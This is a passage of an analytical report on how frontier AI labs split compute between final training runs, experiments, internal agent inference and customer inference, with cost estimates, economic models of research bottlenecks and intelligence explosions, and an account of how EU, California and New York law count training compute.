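The median and 90th percentile together set a minimum for the average. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and another 40% use at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day, even if the other half use nothing. A log-normal distribution, a common shape for quantities with a few very high values, would give an average of about $3,770 with the same median and 90th percentile.

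OpenAI did not say how many people its research organisation has, so the next table gives the number of researchers whose agents would cost as much in a year as GPT-4.5's final run. The midpoint estimate for that run is $390 million. The table assumes 250 working days at the August rate. API prices include a profit margin, so the last column assumes that the compute costs OpenAI 30% of the price.

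| Average use per researcher per day | Researchers needed at API prices | Researchers needed at 30% of API prices |
|---|---|---|
| $940 (minimum) | 1,660 | 5,530 |
| $3,770 (log-normal) | 410 | 1,380 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the $390 million is an estimate of what OpenAI paid for chips. An organisation of one or two thousand researchers could reach that amount only if a few of them used far more than $7,000 a day.

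OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, users at the 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by using many agents at once. But average use suggests that the log-normal estimate of $3,770 per researcher per day is too high. In August, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, or about 25 agent-hours per researcher per day. At the estimated spending, each agent-hour would cost about $150.

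One OpenAI engineer's bill suggests a much lower price. Peter Steinberger ran 100 Codex agents for 30 days, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. If they ran around the clock, each cost about $18 an hour, even on a faster and more expensive setting. The $940 minimum still implies $38 an hour. Researchers may use more expensive models than Steinberger did, but an average near the minimum fits this evidence better.

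Steinberger's bill is also hard to classify. OpenAI pays it as a research investment, but the agents review code and fix bugs for OpenClaw, a software project. Most of this is internal inference but not research compute when classified by purpose.

### Why token counts mislead

Token counts are much larger when they include the tokens a model reads. The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that one OpenAI engineer processed 210 billion tokens in one week of March. At 50 tokens a second, writing that many in a week would take about 7,000 agents running nonstop. Most of the total was almost certainly text that the models read, much of it repeatedly.

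An agent works in many short steps, and at each step the model needs its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier steps. A provider can store (cache) the processed form of that text, so that rereading it costs much less than reading it the first time. Steinberger's agents used 603 billion tokens over 7.6 million requests, an average of 79,000 per request. The bill came to $2.16 per million tokens. Without the faster setting, daily.dev estimates, it would have been about $300,000, or 50 cents per million. Output tokens alone can cost 100 times that rate.

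Reports of the heaviest users are also inconsistent. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the company's current top user with one who had used about 100,000 tokens a month more than six years earlier. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) describes a million-fold increase, which implies about 100 billion tokens a month. The New York Times had reported more than twice that many for a single week. The two figures may measure different things, or that week may have been exceptional.

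According to *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, Meta's employees used a total of 73.7 trillion tokens in 30 days. At Steinberger's two prices, a year of use at that rate would cost between about $450 million and $1.9 billion, more than GPT-4.5's final run cost.

But Meta's total does not measure inference on Meta's chips. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* explains that the count came from an internal leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude. If Meta bought the tokens from Anthropic, they were customer inference for Anthropic and used none of Meta's compute. The leaderboard also gave employees a reason to use tokens they didn't need, since the heaviest users earned titles such as "Token Legend".

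### AI-led work at Anthropic

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic disclosed in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, and that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The French trade publication LeMagIT put the 90% figure in its headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

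None of these figures measures compute. Generating only the finished code would take very little inference. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and contributes 4,500 now. At ten tokens a line, the current output is 45,000 tokens a day, which would cost $2.25 at $50 per million tokens. If Claude generated 100 tokens of reasoning, drafts and tests for every token kept, the daily cost would be $225. The total depends almost entirely on the number of tokens generated per token kept, which a count of finished code doesn't show.

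The share of research that Claude leads is also a poor guide to how much compute goes to inference. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. An agent can do either with little inference while directing a lot of other compute. For example, an hour of an agent's work might cost $20 or $40, but if it spends that hour setting up an experiment that occupies 1,000 GPUs for a day, the experiment costs $48,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Handing more research to AI could therefore increase spending on experiments much more than spending on inference.

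AI has sped up research less than the figures for code might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project shows how large a single internal inference job might be. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

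Without any token count, one could assume that each agent wrote 50 tokens a second:

10,000 agents × 88 hours × 3,600 seconds × 50 tokens ≈ 160 billion tokens

At $10 to $30 per million tokens, the estimated 160 billion or so tokens would cost $1.6 million to $4.8 million. OpenAI puts the actual count at about 130 billion output tokens, so the assumed speed was only slightly too high. The agents used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted.

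Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million. At that price, the Navier–Stokes part would cost $6.5 million. The assumed price was probably too low, because OpenAI used a more capable internal model, whose running costs are unknown.

The remaining uncertainty is how much text the agents reread. If Steinberger's agents wrote about 800 tokens per request, they read roughly 100 tokens for each one they wrote. The table applies that ratio and a lower one to the 130 billion output tokens. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The table uses the $10 figure as the full price for reading text. Its $1 price for cached text is an assumption.

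| Assumptions | Cost of the project | Projects that equal GPT-4.5's final run |
|---|---|---|
| Output at $10 per million, no rereading | $1.3 million | 300 |
| Output at $30, no rereading | $3.9 million | 100 |
| Output at $50, no rereading | $6.5 million | 60 |
| Output at $50, 20 tokens reread for each one written, cached | $9.1 million | 43 |
| Output at $50, 100 tokens reread for each one written, cached | $19.5 million | 20 |
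| Output at $50, 100 tokens reread for each one written, full price | $137 million | 3 |

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That almost rules out the last row and makes the one above it doubtful. A lab would then need about 40 to 300 such projects a year to match GPT-4.5's final run.

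Forty projects of 88 hours fit easily into a year. Ten thousand agents working without a break could complete almost 100 in that time, at a cost of between $130 million and $900 million. So whether internal inference exceeds a large final run could depend on whether a lab keeps thousands of agents busy all year or only for a few days.

Few projects need this many agents. The same effort also solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, using nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours. At the same number of tokens per agent-hour and $50 per million tokens, the output would have cost under $40,000. About 10,000 projects of that size would match GPT-4.5's final training run.

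### Does internal inference exceed final training?

Whether labs use more compute for internal inference than for final training runs depends on what counts as internal inference. If it means only agents working for staff, OpenAI almost certainly did not in 2025. The median researcher there was still using only $14 of inference a day in late March 2026. If usage across researchers followed the same log-normal shape as in August, OpenAI would need about 18,000 researchers for a year of inference at that rate to match the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run, even at full API prices.

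By August 2026, staff agents might have been using compute fast enough to match GPT-4.5's final training run within a year. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the estimate depends on the number of researchers, the heaviest users and OpenAI's profit margin. Average spending over 2026 would be well below the August rate unless use kept growing quickly for the rest of the year.

The claim is more plausible if internal inference also includes data generation, separate evaluations and the rollouts in experiments. Olmo 3 suggests that these can use as much compute as final training, and that amount is only a small share of a frontier lab's budget. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, of which $390 million would be about 2%.

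But GPT-4.5's final run took place in 2024, and final runs in 2026 may cost much more. If Anthropic spent 10% of its compute on final runs in those nine months, for instance, internal inference would have had to exceed $1.9 billion. It may well have exceeded that amount, but token use per researcher and the share of code that Claude writes aren't enough to establish that.

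## Economic models of the split and of what experiments contribute

Accounts and logs show how labs divided their compute, but not whether the division made sense. A lab can make the best use of its budget by spending more on exploration than on the final run, because an improvement it finds in a test multiplies the value of the whole run.

### Why tests can cost more than the run

Suppose a lab has $100 million, and each $10 million it spends on tests makes the final run 30% more effective. The value of the run is the money left for it multiplied by its effectiveness.

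| Tests | Final run | Effectiveness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 million | 1.00 | 100 |
| $20 million | $80 million | 1.69 | 135 |
| $40 million | $60 million | 2.86 | 171 |
| $60 million | $40 million | 4.83 | 193 |
| $80 million | $20 million | 8.16 | 163 |

The lab does best by spending $60 million on tests. Another round would make the run 30% more effective per dollar but take a quarter of the run's remaining budget, leaving it slightly worse overall (1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975). With $200 million, the lab would still do best with a $40 million run and would spend all the extra money on tests. This resembles what Epoch AI thinks happened at OpenAI in 2025, when development spending rose while the flagship model's final run shrank.

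A constant 30% is too high, because labs usually find the easiest improvements first. In a more realistic version, each doubling of spending on tests multiplies the run's effectiveness by 2^b, where b is a fixed number. The best share for the final run is then 1/(1 + b). This follows from the general rule that a firm minimising its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity, the percentage rise in output from 1% more of the input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule throughout its analysis.

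| b | Gain in effectiveness from doubling the tests | Best share for the final run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 67% |
| 1 | 2 times | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times | 33% |
| 9 | 512 times | 10% |

In this model, experiments should use more compute than the final training run whenever doubling their compute would more than double the run's effectiveness. For the final run's share of development compute to be as low as 10%, the estimate for OpenAI in 2024, doubling experiment compute would have to make the run 512 times as effective, which is not credible. The model can explain why experiments might take most of development compute, but not why they would take nine tenths of it.

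Discoveries also help later models, which makes experiments more valuable than their benefit to a single run suggests. Long-run estimates of algorithmic progress include this benefit but still don't close the gap. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, so a lasting 1% increase in effort eventually raises efficiency by 1%. If experiments make up two thirds of research spending and salaries the rest, b is about 0.67, and final runs should get 60% of development compute. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the share for final runs to 42%.

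Much of the remaining gap may exist because not all of the other 90% of OpenAI's development compute went to tests. The model also leaves out commercial reasons to keep a final training run small.

### Balancing training against inference

A lab must also decide how much compute to use for training a model relative to running it. In 2024, Ege Erdil argued in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that the two amounts should be similar. He started from Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers trained models on around 10 trillion tokens, and each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, so the two totals looked roughly equal.

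Erdil's explanation is that labs can trade training compute for inference compute, and the reverse. A lab can train a small model on more data than usual, so that it performs well for its size and takes little compute to run. It can also use less compute in training and have the model reason for longer or make several attempts at each question. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* adds distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, as another way to use more compute in training and less in inference.

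Suppose ten times as much training compute allows a lab to cut inference compute to a tenth with no loss of quality. A lab that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference can switch to 10 and 10, which lowers its total from 101 to 20. More generally, if multiplying training compute by 10^β allows the lab to divide inference compute by 10^α, the split that minimizes total compute gives training a share of α/(α + β). At that split, a small increase in training compute equals the inference compute it saves.

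Erdil took his evidence on these trade-offs from an earlier Epoch AI study. The table applies his formula to the largest trade-off that study found for each of three methods, with the rate of exchange assumed to be constant.

| Method | Training multiplied by up to | Inference divided by up to | Training's best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the amount of data for a model's size | 10^1.2 | 10^0.7 | 37% |
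| Repeated attempts, with costly checking | 10 | 10^1.45 | 59% |
| Repeated attempts, with cheap checking | 10^3 | 10^6 | 67% |

All three results are fairly close to half. The rate of exchange would have to be far more lopsided than the evidence suggests for one kind of spending to be ten times the other.

Erdil's argument assumes that labs can still make these trades and know in advance how much customers will use a model. He thought it would most plausibly fail if labs ran out of known ways to save on inference. He also left out limits on memory speed, and he ignored the falling price of compute, which makes inference next year cheaper than training today.

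Later accounts allow a rough check. By "training", Erdil means training the models that customers use, so the right comparison is between customer inference and final training runs. The table scales the inference figures for MiniMax and Z.ai up to a full year.

| Company | Final runs | Customer inference | Final runs' share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024, investor documents | $480 million | $1.8 billion | 21% |
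| OpenAI, 2024, leaked inference figure | $480 million | $3.77 billion | 11% |
| MiniMax, 2025 | $32 million | $51 million | 39% |
| Z.ai, 2025 | $27 million | $18 million | 60% |

The two Chinese companies fit the prediction well, though both had few customers. The leaked figure puts OpenAI's ratio at almost eight to one, barely within Erdil's tenfold limit. The prediction can fail badly for a single model. If GPT-4o accounted for half of the $1.8 billion, serving it that year cost 25 times the midpoint estimate for its final run. OpenAI may have underestimated demand or run out of ways to make the model cheaper to serve.

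The argument seems to fit total development spending better. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about 1.5 times as much on development as on inference in 2025. But development spending includes experiments, which are not part of Erdil's trade-off. Experiments can also make models cheaper to run, so there may be a similar argument for balancing research against inference, but his numbers don't measure that trade-off.

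### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, forecasts how a leading lab modelled on OpenAI would divide its compute, but calls this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast".

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
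| AI agents doing research | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Customer inference | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring of AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The forecast's 40% for training in 2024 includes attempts to build a next-generation model whether or not they led to a release, so it isn't directly comparable with the estimate that final runs took 7% of OpenAI's compute spending. It is close to OpenAI's own figure for training, which was $3 billion, or 44% of the $6.8 billion total. However, the training described in the forecast wouldn't use that much. It consists of 100,000 H100s pre-training for four months and the same number doing reinforcement learning for two and a half, which together would use only 22% of the chip time in a fleet averaging 250,000 chips.

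The 4% for experiments is harder to defend. OpenAI's research line alone was about 15% of the total, even without the adjustment for amortisation, and Epoch AI concluded that experiments used most of the fleet. Some of the disagreement is about whether large trial runs count as training.

For 2025, the forecast of 30% for customer inference is within the quarter to a half that OpenAI's accounts suggest. The forecast of 3% for AI agents doing research was probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have been 1% or less at the start of 2026. The forecast may have included other kinds of research help, but coding was the main use of agents at the time. OpenAI's statement doesn't show whether the share in July was 5%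 or 50%.

The forecast of total compute has been more accurate. The forecast was that the leading lab would average one million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI's later estimates for OpenAI imply about 900,000 if the fleet grew at a steady rate. For 2026, the forecast assumed spending of $30 billion, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion.

Final runs grew much less than expected. The AI 2027 scenario forecast a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP finishing in February 2026, which is about 17 times the compute of GPT-4.5's training run if GPT-4.5 used 185 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published that month, found compute growth mostly on pace but estimated, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5. Across all the measures it graded,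 including AI capabilities, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. If total compute grew as forecast and the largest run did not, its share of the total shrank.

The large shift in the table comes in 2027, when experiments rise to 35% while agents take only 6%. The forecast's rationale is that AI will make research labour abundant, but labour can't easily replace compute, so experiments will be the constraint and adding more agents would achieve little.

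### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 2 and compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a lab that minimises its costs will use 2% more compute per worker. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They are complements when σ is below 1, and the scarcer input limits output.

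In the standard formula, with equal weights on the two inputs, output is:

output = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labour^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Compute here means compute for experiments, and labour includes people and AI agents. Output is effective research effort, which drives the pace of algorithmic progress. Compute, labour and output all start at 1.

Suppose AI multiplies labour tenfold. With σ = 0.5, r is −1, and output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1.82. If the lab then loses half its compute, the compute term in the denominator doubles and output falls to 1/(1 + 0.05) = 0.95, below its original level of 1. With σ = 2, r is ½, and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² = 4.33. Halving compute then lowers it only to 3.74.

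| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with half the compute as well | Loss from halving compute | Loss if labour had stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 0.95 | 48% | 33% |
| 0.83 | 2.77 | 1.79 | 35% | 30% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 2.24 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 4.33 | 3.74 | 14% | 27% |

Before AI adds any labour, halving compute lowers output by about the same amount whatever the elasticity of substitution (σ), but the effects diverge as labour grows. With σ = 0.5, extra labour makes compute the scarcer input, and a further 1% cut in compute lowers output by 0.91%. With σ = 2, output depends mostly on labour, and the same cut lowers it by only 0.24%. We can therefore learn little from years when people did nearly all the research about how a compute shortage would affect a lab full of AI agents, unless data from those years allow a good estimate of σ.

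### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier labs. They collected 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Staff numbers came from the data company PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, and the price of compute from GPU rental rates. They took wages from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites.

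In the basic version of the model, labs combine labour with raw compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and labs used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute was 2.58, so the two looked like strong substitutes.

The alternative version assumes that research depends on the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models, so it divides research compute by the compute used for training. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because frontier models grew faster than chip prices fell. The estimate of σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

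Both versions start from the fact that labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If the price of compute fell, as in the basic version, labs chose to replace labour with something cheaper, but if the price of an experiment rose, they were paying more for something they couldn't replace.

The data can't show which version is right, because Whitfill and Wu had almost no information on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on reported spending at OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, so the estimate for the alternative version depends only on how staff numbers varied with prices and training compute. They acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

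Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

In the test with different compute prices, even the basic version gives a σ slightly below 1, so the paper's description of the results as qualitatively similar in every case is not quite accurate. The finding that compute and labour are substitutes therefore depends on the price measure as well as the version used.

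### Would compute hold back automated research?

The elasticity matters most in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms at an accelerating pace without new hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that this feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They assumed a σ of 1, at which a shortage of compute slows research but never caps it.

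Epoch AI objected that inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy, citing an estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If labour and compute have equal weights and σ is about 0.7, unlimited labour with fixed compute could make research at most about six times as fast.

Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He gave several reasons why estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research:

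- They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour thousands of times.
- They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best.
- Many are short-run estimates, and companies find better ways to use an abundant input over time. AI agents that think quickly might reorganise research in days or weeks.
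- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a lab can run more of them on the same chips.

Davidson also finds the implied ceilings implausible. He doubts that progress would top out at less than ten times its current speed, because unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every piece of software. He considers a σ between about 0.83 and 1 most likely, and at 0.83 the ceiling is 32 times the current speed.

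Davidson thus accepts that compute and labour are probably complements, but only weak ones. He says that whether σ is 0.83 or 1 makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. It appears to matter earlier under the formula, since 1,000 times the labour raises output about 32-fold at a σ of 1 but only 10-fold at 0.83.

The best reply to Davidson is that cheaper experiments don't help much if labs need to test ideas near the scale of their largest models, because those models grow too. There is some evidence that scale matters. Epoch AI notes that some innovations, including the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, bring larger gains as training compute grows, so a small test could miss much of their value.

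Davidson answers that labs may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of compute. Yet, he says, algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is a good argument against treating the number of such experiments as an absolute limit on progress, but it doesn't show that progress would have been as fast with even fewer. Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, which he defined as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

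*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from limited data that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but finds it unclear whether they must. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour. It does not model experiment compute, which it notes could be a bottleneck and leaves to future research.

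Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates of σ inconclusive and use an approach that doesn't require it. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Even that gain comes to only 9% a point when spread over the 16 points that Claude models gained between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. They expect the gain per point to grow, but a shortage of experiment compute could make it fall.

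OpenAI's 100-fold shift towards coding inference is weak evidence about σ. As AI labour became more useful for its price, the company gave it a larger share of research compute, as one would expect if agents can replace some experiments. But the agents may have mainly replaced human programmers, and their share started near zero because earlier models weren't good enough to use.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the labs. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to reduce costs. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

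### What a limit on research compute would do

In the worked example, a limit that halves experiment compute cuts research output by 48% if σ is 0.5 and by 14% if σ is 2. With σ = 2, the lab could make up the loss by adding about 19% more labour. With σ = 0.5, no amount of labour could make up the loss, because halving compute caps output at 1, its level before AI added any labour.

AI labour also needs compute, so the result depends on whether the limit covers internal inference. Suppose people supply one of the ten units of labour and AI agents supply the other nine. If the limit halves the agents as well as the experiments, labour falls to 5.5 units. The loss with σ = 2 then rises from 14% to 46%, while the loss with σ = 0.5 barely changes, from 48% to 50%. Leaving internal inference out of a limit would weaken it greatly if labour can easily replace experiments, but hardly at all if it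 can't.

If progress depends on near-frontier experiments, how much a limit on research compute slows research also depends on the size of final runs. Halving research compute halves the number of these experiments only if frontier models stay the same size. If a second rule also halved the largest training runs, each experiment would need half as much compute, and the lab could run as many as before. The limit would slow research most if final runs kept growing.

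## What compute thresholds in law count

The main laws on frontier AI use the amount of compute used to train a model to decide which models and developers have extra duties. They don't limit how much compute a lab may use. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, falls between the two thresholds. GPT-4.5 probably exceeded both, since 185 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation come to about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

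In all three laws, the threshold applies to the compute used for one model, not to all the compute a developer uses in a year. Final training runs are a small share of development compute, so a law's effect on research depends on what other compute it counts toward the threshold and which duties extend beyond the final run.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended many parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but not Articles 51 to 55, which contain the threshold and the main duties that follow from it.

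The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. In February, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported, based on an internal note, that reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. It added that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold since.

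California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will send the Legislature recommended changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

The RAISE Act is law but does not take effect until that same day. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026.

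Congress could override both state laws. A House draft from June would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also create a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither appears to have become law by early December.

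### How the EU counts

Under a recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act, training compute includes compute used for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) turned this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are the Commission's own interpretation, and it may revise them after rulings by the EU's Court of Justice.

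The total includes some research compute, because it covers the generation of synthetic training data. If a lab generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it should count the compute for all 100. For Olmo 3, generating and filtering data used about as much electricity as all the final runs combined. But a lab can leave out the compute for generating data that it makes public, because the Commission thinks such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Publishing a dataset therefore lowers the count, even though the model learns just as much from it.

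The guidelines don't mention rollouts, but the general rule covers those in the final run because the released model learned from them. It should also cover rollouts that taught the model little, just as it covers discarded samples. Developers can leave out the compute they use to train a reward model, a separate model that scores the rollouts. The guidelines don't address the compute used to run the reward model, but the general rule suggests this compute counts.

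Most other research doesn't count. Developers can leave out evaluations, failed experiments in data generation, and exploratory projects that improve a model only through what people learn from them. An abandoned run fits this last exclusion unless the lab reuses its weights, the numbers the model has learned. If engineers restart a stopped run from a saved copy, the count includes the work up to that copy but not the work they discarded after it.

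That exclusion may become harder to apply because it covers lessons "learnt by humans", and AI agents now run some experiments. If an agent reads the results of an experiment and rewrites the training code without a person learning anything, the exclusion doesn't literally apply, and the general rule would seem to include the compute. The Commission probably didn't intend this, and the guidelines allow the list of exclusions to change as technology evolves.

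The European Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. If three products each add 10^24 FLOP to a base of 10^25, they would apparently share one total of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

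Developers should estimate the total before pre-training starts, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to pass the threshold. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took slightly more than 10^25.

### How California and New York count

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Rollouts are part of reinforcement learning, so they almost certainly count. It is less clear whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts, because the definition doesn't mention it. A regulator could argue that the lab uses this compute to train the model, while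 the lab could reply that the statute lists only work on the model itself.

A model that a lab reserves for its own staff is still a frontier model if its training used enough compute. A failed run can also make a lab a "frontier developer", because the term includes anyone who has started training such a model and intends to use enough compute. If a lab plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and stops it after a month, the lab is already a frontier developer, although the run adds nothing to the total for its next model. A company that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model apparently doesn't become a frontier developer, since the test is how much compute the company itself uses.

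New York's definition is very similar. IRMI, a risk management publisher, also gives the figure as 10^26 operations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the total as the original run plus any later modifications. The law exempts accredited universities doing academic research. It applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, which might include a model that only a lab's New York staff can use.

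The table gives the wording that decides whether each activity counts. The New York phrases come from IRMI and Morrison Foerster.

| Activity | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | No, if they help "only through lessons learnt by humans"; yes, if the model reuses their weights | Not towards another model's total, but "initiated the training of" can cover the run itself | Not towards another model's total: "original training run" |
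| Small experiments | No: "exploratory research projects" | No: outside "the original training run" | No: outside the "original training run" |
| Unreleased models | No, while "used for research, development or prototyping activities" | Yes, each with its own total: "was trained", with no mention of release | Yes, each with its own total: "was trained" |
| Synthetic data | Yes, "including discarded data", unless it is public | Unclear: not named | Unclear, as in California |
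| Rollouts | Yes, in the model's own training: "all compute that contributed or will contribute" | Yes, in the model's own training: "reinforcement learning" | Yes, in the model's own training: "any subsequent modifications" |
| Fine-tuning | Yes: "fine-tuning" | Yes: "any subsequent fine-tuning" | Yes: "any subsequent modifications" |
| Customer inference | No: adds nothing "to the model's capabilities" | No: covers computing power used "to train" | No: "trained using" |
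| Internal inference | Only if it produces rollouts or private training data | Only rollouts, and perhaps training data: "to train" | Only rollouts, and perhaps training data: "trained using" |

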